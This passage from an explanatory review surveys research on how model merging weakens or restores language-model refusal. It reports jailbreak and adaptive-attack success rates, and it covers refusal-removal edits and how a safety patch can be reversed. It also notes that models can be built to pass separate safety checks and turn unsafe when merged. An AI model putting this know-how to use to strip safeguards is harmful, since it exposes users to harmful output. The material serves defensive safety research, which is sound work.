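Ma and colleagues then ran an adaptive test, an automated search for jailbreaks, on a random sample of 50 requests. Before the search, with the mathematics vector at a strength of 0.6, Qwen and Llama had looked about equally safe on these requests, with attack success rates of 10% and 6%. The search raised Qwen's rate to 28% and Llama's to 12%. With five times the search budget, Qwen's rate reached 40%, while Llama's stayed at 12%. Across Qwen's mathematics merges, the adaptive test raised the attack success rate by an average of 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 25).

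They also tried a small set of publicly known jailbreak prompts and extended this test to three more chat models. The results below are for the mathematics vector at a strength of 0.6.

| Chat model | Plain requests, before merging | Plain requests, after | Jailbreak prompts, before merging | Jailbreak prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
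| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

Gemma looked safest on plain requests but gave harmful answers to 60% of jailbreak prompts. It was just as vulnerable before merging, so merging did not cause this weakness. Qwen2.5-7B's vulnerability also predated the merge. Only Qwen2.5-14B became noticeably worse, by 8 requests out of 50.

Ma and colleagues group the jailbreak prompts with their adaptive attacks, but they used the same prompts on every model. With just one of these prompts, the merged Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 74% of requests. A fixed test could therefore have found this weakness if it had included a few jailbreak prompts as well as plain requests.

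The ranking of models also depends on the attack. The automated search succeeded on 4% of requests to the merged Gemma and 32% to the merged Phi-4-mini, the reverse of the order with jailbreak prompts. Ma and colleagues attribute Gemma's low figure to the search working poorly on that model within its fixed budget. That is plausible, given how easily jailbreak prompts succeeded on Gemma, but it means Phi-4-mini looks robust mainly because they used jailbreak prompts to compare the models. It is safest to judge each model by its highest attack success rate, and to treat even that as a lower limit on its vulnerability.

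The researchers had planned to make a general gap between fixed and adaptive tests their main claim only if the gap averaged more than 15 points. The gap was large in some models and almost absent in others, so they openly switched to a narrower claim, that fixed scores do not predict resistance to attack. The results from the six models support this claim well.

### Screening a task vector before merging

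A developer would ideally like to spot a dangerous task vector without merging it or running any attacks. Ma and colleagues propose a test that uses only weights:

1. Calculate the safety vector between the chat model and an uncensored copy.
2. In each layer, find the few directions that account for most of this vector. Together they form the safety subspace, S.
3. Calculate how much of the new task vector τ lies in that subspace.

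The overlap is a share of squared length:

overlap = ‖P_S τ‖² / ‖τ‖²

Here P_S τ is the part of τ inside the safety subspace. A method called SubSafe-Merge removes this part before adding the rest to the chat model:

new weights = chat weights + λ × (τ − P_S τ)

Suppose the weights have two coordinates and the safety subspace is the first one, which the projection sets to zero. A skill vector of (0.1, 2) has a 0.25% overlap with the safety subspace, so the projection changes it only slightly, to (0, 2). An uncensoring vector of (−3, 0.2) has a 99.6% overlap, and the projection reduces it to (0, 0.2).

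The real vectors separated just as clearly. Those for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law overlapped with the subspace by about 0.1%, while the uncensored vector overlapped by 99%. The 99% was almost guaranteed, because Ma and colleagues had used the same kind of edit to define the subspace. The low overlaps are also weak evidence by themselves, because a random change would barely overlap with so few directions either.

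With the uncensored vector at a strength of 0.6, SubSafe-Merge lowered the attack success rate on plain requests from 46% to 18% for Qwen and from 31% to 18% for Llama. Mathematics scores hardly changed. This test can't show whether the method keeps the useful part of a merge, because the uncensored vector had no new skill to keep. SubSafe-Merge removed 99.3% of the vector's squared length, leaving it about 8% as long as before, so the result is almost the original chat model.

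Harder cases show the limits of the method:

- An uncensored copy of Qwen made by fine-tuning had an overlap of only 0.1%, the same as a skill vector. Merging it raised the attack success rate on plain requests from 20% to 47%, and the projection reduced that only to 45%.
- A copy made with a different refusal-removal recipe had an overlap of 32%. The projection lowered the merged model's rate from 62% to 42%, still twice the original rate.
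- A vector from fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday instructions had an overlap of 3.4%. It raised the rate to 28%, and the projection did not help.
- With the uncensored vector, the projection returned Mistral to its original 48% on plain requests, but its rate under adaptive attack stayed at 66%, compared with 50% before merging.

The overlap also failed to show which of six public uncensored copies of Qwen were more dangerous. The copy with the lowest overlap answered 63% of harmful requests, while another with nearly as low an overlap answered 21%, about the same as the ordinary chat model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the test reliably detects only edits made with the recipe that defined the subspace, and that questioning the other model directly is more sensitive. A low overlap therefore doesn't justify skipping direct questioning.

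### Refusal can survive while harm classification fails

Safety includes more than refusal, and one safety behaviour can displace another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (July 2026) fine-tuned two copies of the chat version of Gemma-3-1B, one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse jailbreak prompts. They then merged the two models in equal proportions by different methods, including SLERP, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

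| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% |

All four merged models kept most of the refusal specialist's resistance to jailbreaks, but they also kept its tendency to refuse harmless prompts, and none kept much of the grading skill. Testing only for jailbreak resistance would not have revealed either problem.

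On the grading task, random guesses among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so a model that scores below 1% is presumably refusing or answering in some other form instead of giving a grade. The original chat model scored 0.3%, probably for a similar reason. The merged models stopped reporting harm levels correctly, but they may still distinguish those levels internally, as some fine-tuned models do after they stop refusing. A probe trained on the merged models' activations could check this.

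Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that each model needed for its task. Of the heads that only the grading specialist needed, 43% were still necessary in the plain average and 67% in the SLERP merge, even though the two merged models had almost identical weights and scores. The set of necessary heads evidently depends on how the search happens to run, so it is a poor guide to where the grading skill was lost.

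### Did the longer task vector win?

The two task vectors were almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.011), so they did not change the model in opposite directions. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer, probably because its training set had about 29 times as many examples. Choudhary and colleagues think this difference in length caused the collapse. Their explanation fits TIES well, since TIES resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in favor of the refusal vector.

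The difference in the vectors' lengths does not fully explain why the grading skill failed under plain averaging. Adding (0, 4.5) to (1, 0) gives (1, 4.5), which points mostly along the longer vector but still contains all of the shorter one. Averaging halves both vectors, whatever their lengths. The grading skill must therefore have failed because half its vector was not enough, because the refusal vector changed the answers to the same prompts, or for both reasons.

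If the refusal vector did change those answers, weight disentanglement failed, which can happen even when two vectors are at right angles. Given a harmful medical prompt, one specialist should grade it and the other should refuse, so the merged model has to favour one response even if the two vectors change no weights in common.

To test the effect of training set size, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples, the same number used for the grading specialist. The share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%.

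| Method | Correct grades, full data | Correct grades, matched data | Jailbreaks refused, full data | Jailbreaks refused, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 12.7% | 10.5% | 81.1% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 0.4% | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 20.0% | 85.3% | 29.2% |

Choudhary and colleagues treat this as causal support for the size explanation. The result for DARE with TIES supports it, although that merge gained a little grading ability and lost most of its refusals. The other results count against it. With plain averaging, grading got slightly worse when the refusal vector shrank, as one might expect if halving the grading vector had already caused most of the loss.

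The experiment is inconclusive because the retrained specialist was also worse at refusing, at 77% instead of 88%. The vector's length may also have shrunk much less than the number of large weight changes. Choudhary and colleagues suggest scaling the original vectors to equal length before merging them. A simpler check would be to add half the grading vector to the chat model without any refusal vector. If that model also failed to grade prompts, the refusal vector could not be the main cause.

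Image models provide better evidence that task vectors of unequal length can harm a merge. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) merged eight versions of CLIP after training one of them at ten times the usual learning rate, which made its task vector five to seven times as long. Average accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task addition and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES. When they adjusted the vectors' lengths and briefly retrained each model to recover its own skill, accuracy rose to 70.0% and 73.1%.

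The retraining seems to matter. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports that simply shrinking every vector to the length of the shortest was not an effective fix in its image tasks. A vector that is too short may no longer produce its original behaviour.

Language models can have much larger imbalances. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two mathematics models with the same starting weights and dataset, one on example answers and the other with reinforcement learning. The first model's task vector was about 30 times as long as the second's. This difference is more striking than the vectors having opposite signs for 45% of weights, since unrelated vectors would disagree on about half. If a developer taught a safety behaviour through reinforcement learning, its task vector might also be tiny compared with that of a skill learned from examples, and a merge could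 easily lose the behaviour.

### Why testing the parents is not enough

The same parents can produce merged models with very different levels of safety. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained five specialists from each of three small Qwen 3.5 models, in mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety, then merged all five at each size. The table shows how often the largest merged model, with four billion weights, refused a fixed set of harmful requests. "Normal training" means stopping each specialist's training when its loss on separate validation data was lowest.

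| Method | Refusals after normal training | Refusals after training five times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Greedy soup | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Task addition | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| TIES | 53.5% | 64.0% |
| DARE with TIES | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The merging method made a large difference here, unlike in the experiments with a single task vector. Simple averaging scales each of the five vectors, including the refusal vector, to one fifth of its strength. The greedy soup selected specialists only by accuracy on the other tasks, so it could leave out the safety specialist. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that TIES does better because refusal depends on a fairly concentrated set of weight changes, which trimming keeps.

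Even with TIES, longer training was not reliably safer. In the two-billion-weight model, refusals fell from 36.0% after normal training to 16.5% after training three times as long. Measuring loss barriers would not have helped much to predict such problems. The average barrier between pairs of specialists stayed below 0.35 after the longest training, although simple averaging then removed most refusals from the largest model.

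A merged model can also be safer than tests on one of its parents suggest. *BYOL* (2026) describes merges that add Chichewa and Māori to Gemma 3 chat models. The parents specialized in those languages did worse than the original chat models on three tests of bias and toxicity, but the merged models nearly matched the originals. All three tests were in English, so they do not show whether the merged models were equally safe in Chichewa or Māori.

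Blending a chat model back towards its pretrained base is riskier. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), this reduced safety on a toxicity test to roughly the base model's level but barely changed scores for hazardous knowledge. The paper argues that such a blend must be at least as safe as the base model alone. That is a reasonable expectation for ordinary models, but blending weights does not guarantee that the resulting model's behaviour will fall between its parents'. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can build models that pass safety checks separately but become unsafe when merged.

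A well-aligned chat model often still refuses direct harmful requests after a developer merges in a narrow skill, but it usually keeps any existing weakness to jailbreaks too. Finer safety skills, such as judging how harmful something is, seem easier to lose. Testing the parent models can reveal inherited weaknesses, but not how their weight changes will interact at the chosen merging strengths. The developer therefore has to test the merged model on direct harmful requests, several kinds of attack and harmless prompts, and separately test any other safety skill it is supposed to have.

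## Can lost safety be restored by editing weights?

A developer whose fine-tuned model has stopped refusing harmful requests can train it to refuse again. But makers of chat models rarely release their safety data, and substitute data is often worse. The developer can instead calculate a repair from existing weights, such as those of the chat model it was fine-tuned from, sometimes without any safety data.

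### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, which stands for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". They describe the damaged specialist as a chat model plus a useful task change, minus some amount of a safety vector δ:

specialist = chat model + task change − λ × δ

repaired model = specialist + γ × δ

If γ equals λ, the safety terms cancel. Nobody knows λ for a real model, so the researchers used a γ of 0.5 throughout.

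Calculating δ requires a less safe counterpart of the chat model. The pretrained base is a poor choice because chat training usually teaches helpfulness and harmlessness together. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the weights of this "unaligned" copy from those of the original. RESTA needs the specialist, the chat model it was fine-tuned from, and the unaligned copy. All three must come from the same checkpoint, or δ would change the wrong weights in the specialist.

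Bhardwaj and colleagues tested five specialists, trained on code, mathematics, or everyday instructions in English, Chinese or Hindi. On 196 harmful questions not used to make δ, the chat model gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time. RESTA lowered the average rate from 18.2% to 5.9% for specialists trained with LoRA, and from 10.6% to 1.5% for those trained by changing all the weights. Task scores changed little. Mathematics went from 31.4% to 31.8% with full training, and the largest relative loss was in coding with LoRA, from 15.9% to 14.6%. The study did not measure wrongful refusals, so some of the improvement could come from a general reluctance to answer.

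The vector came from English questions but partly worked in Vietnamese too. Specialist models trained with LoRA on English or Chinese instructions gave harmful answers to 54% of the Vietnamese questions before the repair and 27% after it, compared with 10% for the chat model.

RESTA's equations describe the damage as movement back along δ, which may not be what happens. In Ma and colleagues' study, an uncensored copy made by fine-tuning barely overlapped with the safety subspace, which they had calculated from a different recipe. Adding δ could still help such a model by strengthening refusal through other weights, but it would not exactly reverse the damage. The result is hard to predict. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that RESTA reduced unsafe answers from 80% to 2% in a coding model and from 47% to 4% in a mathematics model, but raised them from 8% to 23% in a medical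 model.

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, start from the same kind of pair but subtract in the other direction, which gives a harm vector:

h = harmful copy − chat model

repaired model = specialist − λ × trim(h)

Subtracting *h* is the same as adding a safety vector. Trimming keeps only the largest 10% of the changes, as in TIES, because subtracting more reduced general knowledge. The full method then steers the repaired model's activations towards those seen with safe answers. The table shows the two steps separately for harmful requests, but the task and wrongful-refusal scores are for the full method.

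| Specialist | Harmful answers: before | After weight edit | After full method | Task score: before | After | Wrongful refusals: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 79.6% | 51.4% | 37.7% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| LlamaMath | 56.7% | 20.0% | 15.6% | 25.6% | 24.7% | 10.4% | 7.4% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2% | 62.1% | 51.5% | 29% | 27% | 7.4% | 5.7% |

The weight edit accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers, but two of the three specialists still answered over half of the harmful requests after it. Wrongful refusals fell slightly, which is encouraging because a cruder edit would probably have raised them. However, the counts are small (WizardMath's percentages match a fall from 14 refusals to 6 out of 230 prompts), and Hazra and colleagues did not report wrongful refusals for the weight edit alone.

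### Moving back towards the parent

A developer can avoid harmful training data altogether by blending the specialist with its chat parent. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used the ordinary straight line between the two models:

repaired model = (1 − λ) × chat parent + λ × specialist

Interpolating between the weights of the chat parent and its fine-tuned child gives the parent plus λ times the task vector, so the repair weakens every change that fine-tuning made. It needs just these two models, but it works only if performance holds up at the weights in between, as it usually does when the child was lightly fine-tuned.

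The results for each task are averages of three LoRA runs. Harmful answers were measured on HEx-PHI, a fixed list of 330 harmful instructions. The medical score measures how closely an answer resembles a real doctor's reply, which is a weak test of medical skill.

| Specialist | Harmful answers: parent | Specialist | Blend | Task score: parent | Specialist | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, medicine | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.574 |
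| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 71.6% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 9.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% | 0.527 | 0.575 | 0.572 |

The blends kept nearly all of the new skill, and some even improved on it, but none became as safe as its parent.

One possible reason that weakening a task vector removes the harm but leaves the skill is that refusal can switch abruptly. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of a refusing first token from 3 (a probability of 95%) to −1 (27%). If the effect is proportional to λ, an equal blend of the original and fine-tuned weights has log-odds of 1 (73%). These safety tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the blended model would refuse every time. A user who samples answers at random could still get past the refusal about a quarter of the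 time, so a greedy test can make a partial repair look complete.

The choice of λ also matters. Farn and colleagues chose it by task performance on validation data, not safety. When they applied DARE to the medical task vector before blending, the blended model gave harmful answers to 23.4% of requests, compared with 4.1% without DARE. DARE preserves a task vector's expected effect, so this difference may come mostly from the selected λ. Developers who care about safety should also measure it when choosing λ.

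A specialist trained directly from a pretrained base has no chat parent to return to. MergeAlign combines a domain vector with an alignment vector instead:

merged model = base + λ_d × (domain specialist − base) + λ_a × (chat model − base)

This calculation requires the base, the specialist and a chat model. Both vectors must start from the same base for their effects to add.

### Changing only the suspect layers

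Blending every layer may weaken useful changes that had nothing to do with safety. Safe LoRA tries to find the layers that fine-tuning damaged by comparing each layer's update with the direction of chat training:

V = chat weights − base weights

C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW

Here ΔW is the specialist's LoRA update to the layer, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If ρ falls below a chosen threshold, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. The method needs the pretrained base, its chat version and a specialist fine-tuned from that chat version. With unrelated models, the columns of V and ΔW would correspond to different features, so ρ would be meaningless.

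The replacement is usually called a projection, but C is only an approximate one. Suppose V is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.4 and 0.3. V covers both dimensions, so an exact projection onto V's directions would leave every two-dimensional update unchanged, and every update would pass the test. C instead multiplies the two coordinates by 0.32 and 0.18. It changes the size of the update and gives more weight to the directions in which chat training changed the layer most.

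Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep the test but change the repair. They fine-tune another copy of the chat model on harmful prompts with safe answers, and blend its update ΔW_s into the layers that fail:

new ΔW = α × ΔW + (1 − α) × ΔW_s

All the methods were tested on the same four specialists. Each cell below gives the task score, then the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a fixed test. SafeInstruct adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data instead of editing weights, and its results show how much the extra data can help.

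| Model | Llama-2-7B, mathematics | Llama-2-7B, medicine | Qwen2-7B, mathematics | Qwen2-7B, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 22.7% / 5.0% | 55.2% / 5.0% | 58.4% / 18.2% | 73.6% / 18.2% |
| Specialist | 27.4% / 27.8% | 72.6% / 12.5% | 70.1% / 25.3% | 79.6% / 26.0% |
| SafeInstruct | 26.0% / 7.5% | 71.2% / 12.2% | 72.7% / 13.7% | 80.0% / 12.5% |
| RESTA | 24.9% / 7.5% | 57.1% / 5.8% | 60.7% / 18.8% | 75.8% / 18.5% |
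| Safe LoRA | 26.2% / 10.2% | 71.4% / 10.7% | 74.4% / 22.3% | 82.8% / 19.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 27.0% / 7.5% | 72.2% / 8.1% | 72.9% / 8.2% | 80.3% / 8.5% |

RESTA brought the specialists close to their parents in both safety and task skill, so it apparently erased most of the specialization. This differs from Bhardwaj and colleagues' own results, even though Djuhera and colleagues tuned RESTA's settings. Safe LoRA preserved task skill best on Qwen but restored less safety.

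SafeMERGE had the best balance, but on Qwen it went beyond restoring lost safety. Its mathematics specialist gave harmful answers 8.2% of the time, less than half the parent's rate, probably because of the additional safety training, which used up to 2,500 examples. Since SafeInstruct also made Qwen safer than its parent, some of SafeMERGE's advantage over RESTA and Safe LoRA comes from the extra data. Djuhera and colleagues did not report wrongful refusals in this comparison, and further training on refusals might well increase them.

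SubSafe-Merge also uses a low-rank safety subspace, but as a precaution before merging.

A low ρ is weak evidence that a layer has become unsafe, because V contains all the effects of chat training. Fine-tuning that teaches medical vocabulary may move weights outside those directions without affecting refusal. Detection and repair can still work together, as they did here, but detection needs its own test, such as repairing the same number of randomly chosen layers and checking whether safety improves less.

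### Purer vectors and smaller edits

EnchTable attempts to produce a safety vector that interferes less with other skills. Wu and colleagues train it on a linear approximation of the network, much as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did to make CLIP's task vectors interfere less. They call this "distillation", although it separates a weight change from other effects and does not train a student on a teacher's answers. The edit covers attention and feed-forward blocks:

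repaired model = specialist + scaled safety vector

The coarse and fine scaling steps both reduce conflict with the specialist's task vector. The method needs the model the specialist started from and a well-aligned "surrogate" with the specialist's architecture. Matching architecture alone would not make the vector's weights correspond, so the surrogate should also come from the same family of checkpoints.

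On medical questions, where adding RESTA's vector had backfired, EnchTable had an unsafe rate of 0.2% and a utility score of 0.738. The best earlier method in the comparison had 4.8% and 0.569.

C-ΔΘ restricts the edit to a circuit, a small part of the network that produces refusal:

new weights = old weights + mask × weight change

The mask is 1 for weights in the circuit and 0 elsewhere. Researchers must first be able to locate the circuit in one model, and the edit can transfer to a related model only if the same weights serve the same function there. Smaller edits should preserve more of a specialist model's skill, but the circuit's location may differ even between similar models. Choudhary and colleagues found quite different sets of necessary attention heads in two merged models that behaved almost identically.

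### A patch for public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a repair on models that other people had published, whereas researchers usually test repairs on specialists they trained themselves. They found 2,688 descendants of four small models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, filtered them by documentation, and picked a varied panel by hand. The panel included eight relatives of the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B and four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B. Some wrote code or called software tools, some had been trained on harmful data, and one had been deliberately edited to remove its refusal direction. The Llama group also included the pretrained base. The panel is not a random sample, so its average does not show how unsafe public models are in general.

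The patch (SDA) turns a steering direction into a permanent weight change:

1. Run the chat parent on harmful and harmless prompts, and record the activations at the last token before the answer.
2. In each layer, calculate the usual refusal direction (harmful average minus harmless average) and scale it to length 1. Call this *v*.
3. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, calculate ΔW = λ × *v*(*v*ᵀW).
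4. Store the changes once for the family and add them to any specialist with the same parent.

The main version uses a λ of 0.2 for the small models, so it adds 20% of the parent matrix's output along *v* to the specialist's. If the parent's output along *v* is 3 and the specialist's is only 1, the patched total is 1.6. On a harmless prompt where the parent's output is −1, the patch subtracts 0.2, so it pushes harmful and harmless prompts further apart. This works only if the specialist still uses *v* and the inputs to W in the same way as its parent. The Llama and Qwen directions had a cosine similarity of about −0.05, so each family needed its own patch.

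Han and Takahashi grouped 15 benchmarks into four scores, with higher being better for each. "Cyber" measures resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks, and "acceptance" is the share of harmless but sensitive-looking prompts that the model answers. They also applied RESTA to the Llama group, along with SafetyLock, which steers activations while the model runs.

| Model | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | General ability |
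|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | |
| Chat parent | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Specialists, average | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | | | |
| Chat parent | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 |
| Specialists, average | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 |
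| With SDA | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |

On Llama, SDA raised average safety above the parent's level. RESTA improved safety less but made wrongful refusals slightly rarer, while SafetyLock made them much more common. The general scores are little help in judging side effects because the models already did so poorly on those tests.

The Qwen specialists' main problem was wrongful refusal. Their acceptance had fallen by 20 points, while their safety had not fallen on average. The patch raised the safety score but lowered acceptance by about 2 more points, so it was the wrong repair for that kind of damage.

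Averages also hide cases where the patch made a model worse. Across the four scores, the patch improved a Llama model trained on content-safety data by 6.5 points and the pretrained base by 6.1. But it made three specialized Llama models 1 to 2 points worse, including one for code and one for cybersecurity. The copy without a refusal direction improved by only 1.1 points, as one might expect, since the patch adds back just a fifth of the parent's signal.

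The cosine similarity between a specialist's refusal direction and its parent's did not predict success. The content-safety model gained the most with a similarity of only 0.18, while one of the models that got worse had a similarity of 0.98.

Larger models had clearer side effects. In four relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, safety rose by 1.3 points and acceptance fell by 4.4. In four versions of Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose by 5.6 points, but acceptance fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5.

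The scoring itself is a serious weakness. Three language models judged every answer, and the majority decided. They all agreed on only 22% of answers, when three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. The judges' individual verdicts gave very different changes in safety on nearly the same panels:

| Judge | Llama specialists | Qwen specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | +8.5 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +12.1 | −3.0 |
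| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.1 | −22.0 |

Two of the three judges found no safety gain for Llama, and two found a loss for Qwen. Han and Takahashi say their measured gains indicate only direction, not size, but even the direction depends on the judge. The study gives good evidence that one patch can have very different effects across a model family, but much weaker evidence that the patch restores safety.

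### What else does a safety vector contain?

As in the Olmo example, the difference between a chat model and its base model includes style and instruction following as well as safety. Subtracting Bhardwaj and colleagues' unaligned copy instead of the base model removes much of the style and instruction following from the difference, but not all. Their training examples all paired harmful questions with compliant answers, so the copy may have learned the style of those answers as well as compliance.

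Interpolation is even less selective. Farn and colleagues found that blending Llama-3-8B specialists with their parent model restored most of the specialists' lost ability to follow instructions. A lower attack success rate after blending is therefore not evidence of a separate safety component in the weights.

A simple control would train two copies of the chat model for the same number of steps. One would see harmful questions with compliant answers, and the other harmless questions with answers of similar length and style. Subtracting the first copy from the second gives:

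(chat + style) − (chat + style + compliance) = −compliance

The style changes cancel if the two copies learn them in the same way and their effects are additive. The researchers could then check whether the resulting vector changes refusal without affecting answer length or instruction following on harmless prompts. They should also compare it with a random vector of equal length, and with interpolation that reduces task skill by the same amount. If interpolation restores as much safety, the vector adds little.

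Han and Takahashi's experiments show how much the choice of comparison prompts matters. Their main direction used harmless prompts from tests of wrongful refusal and general ability. For two specialists that had responded badly, they replaced these with ordinary Alpaca instructions and kept the harmful prompts and strength the same.

| Specialist | Safety: original comparison | Alpaca comparison | Acceptance: original comparison | Alpaca comparison |
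|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasoning instructions | +0.5 | +1.1 | −4.8 | +1.2 |
| Qwen, harmful data | +4.6 | +1.6 | −4.2 | +4.5 |

The original direction pushed the models away from their response to sensitive but harmless prompts, which probably made them refuse more of those prompts. The Alpaca version avoided this, though it left Qwen somewhat less safe than the original direction did. Two specialists are too few to establish that Alpaca is the better comparison in general.

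### Undoing the repair

Anyone who has the repaired weights and the vector can undo the repair by subtracting the vector. In the SDA formula, setting λ to −1 removes everything that the parent's matrix writes along *v*, which is the usual way to remove refusal from a chat model. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to restrict the release of their directions. The restriction offers limited protection when the chat parent is public, because extracting the directions took them only one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

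An attacker could also undo the repair without the vector, by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. Bhardwaj and colleagues used only 100 such examples to make their unaligned copy. A user who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot do any of this, so reversibility is a risk mainly when the weights are available or the provider sells fine-tuning. Reversibility also helps developers, who can remove a patch that causes too many wrongful refusals.

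Harmless training may undo the repair too. Guo and colleagues' chat models had perfect refusal scores but lost most of their safety after training on 100 everyday examples. There is no obvious reason why a repair that only moves a specialist back towards such a parent would last longer than the parent's own safety did. The main experiments on RESTA, Safety Arithmetic, interpolation, SafeMERGE and SDA did not test this. A direct test would repair a specialist, continue its original fine-tuning, and measure safety every few steps. Until someone runs that test, a developer should reapply and retest the repair after every round of training, which takes little work when one vector can be used for a whole model family.

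Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the patched model, are a similar gap in testing. Wu and colleagues report that EnchTable resisted static and dynamic jailbreaks, and did better against adversarial prompts than safety models released by the model developers. Farn and colleagues deliberately left out jailbreaks. Han and Takahashi included 1,400 fixed jailbreak prompts but no adaptive attacks. The fixed tests used for the other methods could easily miss a remaining weakness, just as tests with plain requests missed one in Mistral after SubSafe-Merge repaired it.

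## Can safety training be moved to a new base model?

A developer who pretrains a new base model normally has to repeat the chat training, including the part that teaches refusal. A cheaper option is to reuse the weight change from the previous generation:

new chat model = new base + (old chat model − old base)

The two bases need the same number and shape of layers and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The result also depends on how the bases are related:

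- The new base may be the old one after further pretraining, which makes the two relatives.
- It may have the same architecture but separate pretraining, so the same feature can sit in different places.
- It may have a different architecture, so the weights do not pair up at all.

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary abilities such as mathematics, and refusal may not transfer in the same way.

### Adding old chat training to an updated base

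If the new base continues from the old one, rearranging the formula is informative:

new chat model = old chat model + (new base − old base)

Adding the weight changes from chat training to the new base gives exactly the same weights as adding the changes from the new pretraining to the old chat model. This is task addition from a common checkpoint, and it can fail as other merges do, because the two changes interact or because the larger one outweighs the smaller. The second is a real risk because continued pretraining can move the weights much farther than fine-tuning does.

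Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tested a case in which the new base model was known to descend from the old one. They trained Llama 3.1 further on the invented biography of a neuroscientist, then added the weight changes from the existing chat training. The resulting models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, each answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the biography correctly, while the ordinary chat models answered none. The 8B model followed instructions about as well as the ordinary chat version, but it scored 60.4% instead of 69.5% on programming and 56.5% instead of 67.9% on using software tools. The extra pretraining of the 8B model lasted only 125 steps, so this is weak evidence about a base model trained on trillions of new tokens.

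A more realistic experiment added Llama 3's chat training to the Llama 3.1 base model. The table gives the results for the 70B models.

| Test | Llama 3 chat | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3 chat training | Llama 3.1 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 82.0% | 78.5% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.5% | 66.2% | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5% | 39.0% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
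| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 50.0% | 16.2% | 49.8% | 66.2% |
| Using software tools (API-Bank) | 85.2% | 13.3% | 82.9% | 90.0% |

Cao and colleagues report that the transferred model reached about 95% of the new chat model's performance on average. The old Llama 3 chat model does equally well by that measure, so the result is good evidence that the transfer preserved the old chat training, but not that the new base improved the model.

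Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved the chat training in both directions between the 8B versions.

| 8B model | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 55.6% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3 chat | 81.1% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3 base + Llama 3.1 chat training | 82.8% | 44.7% | 70.0% | 76.6% |
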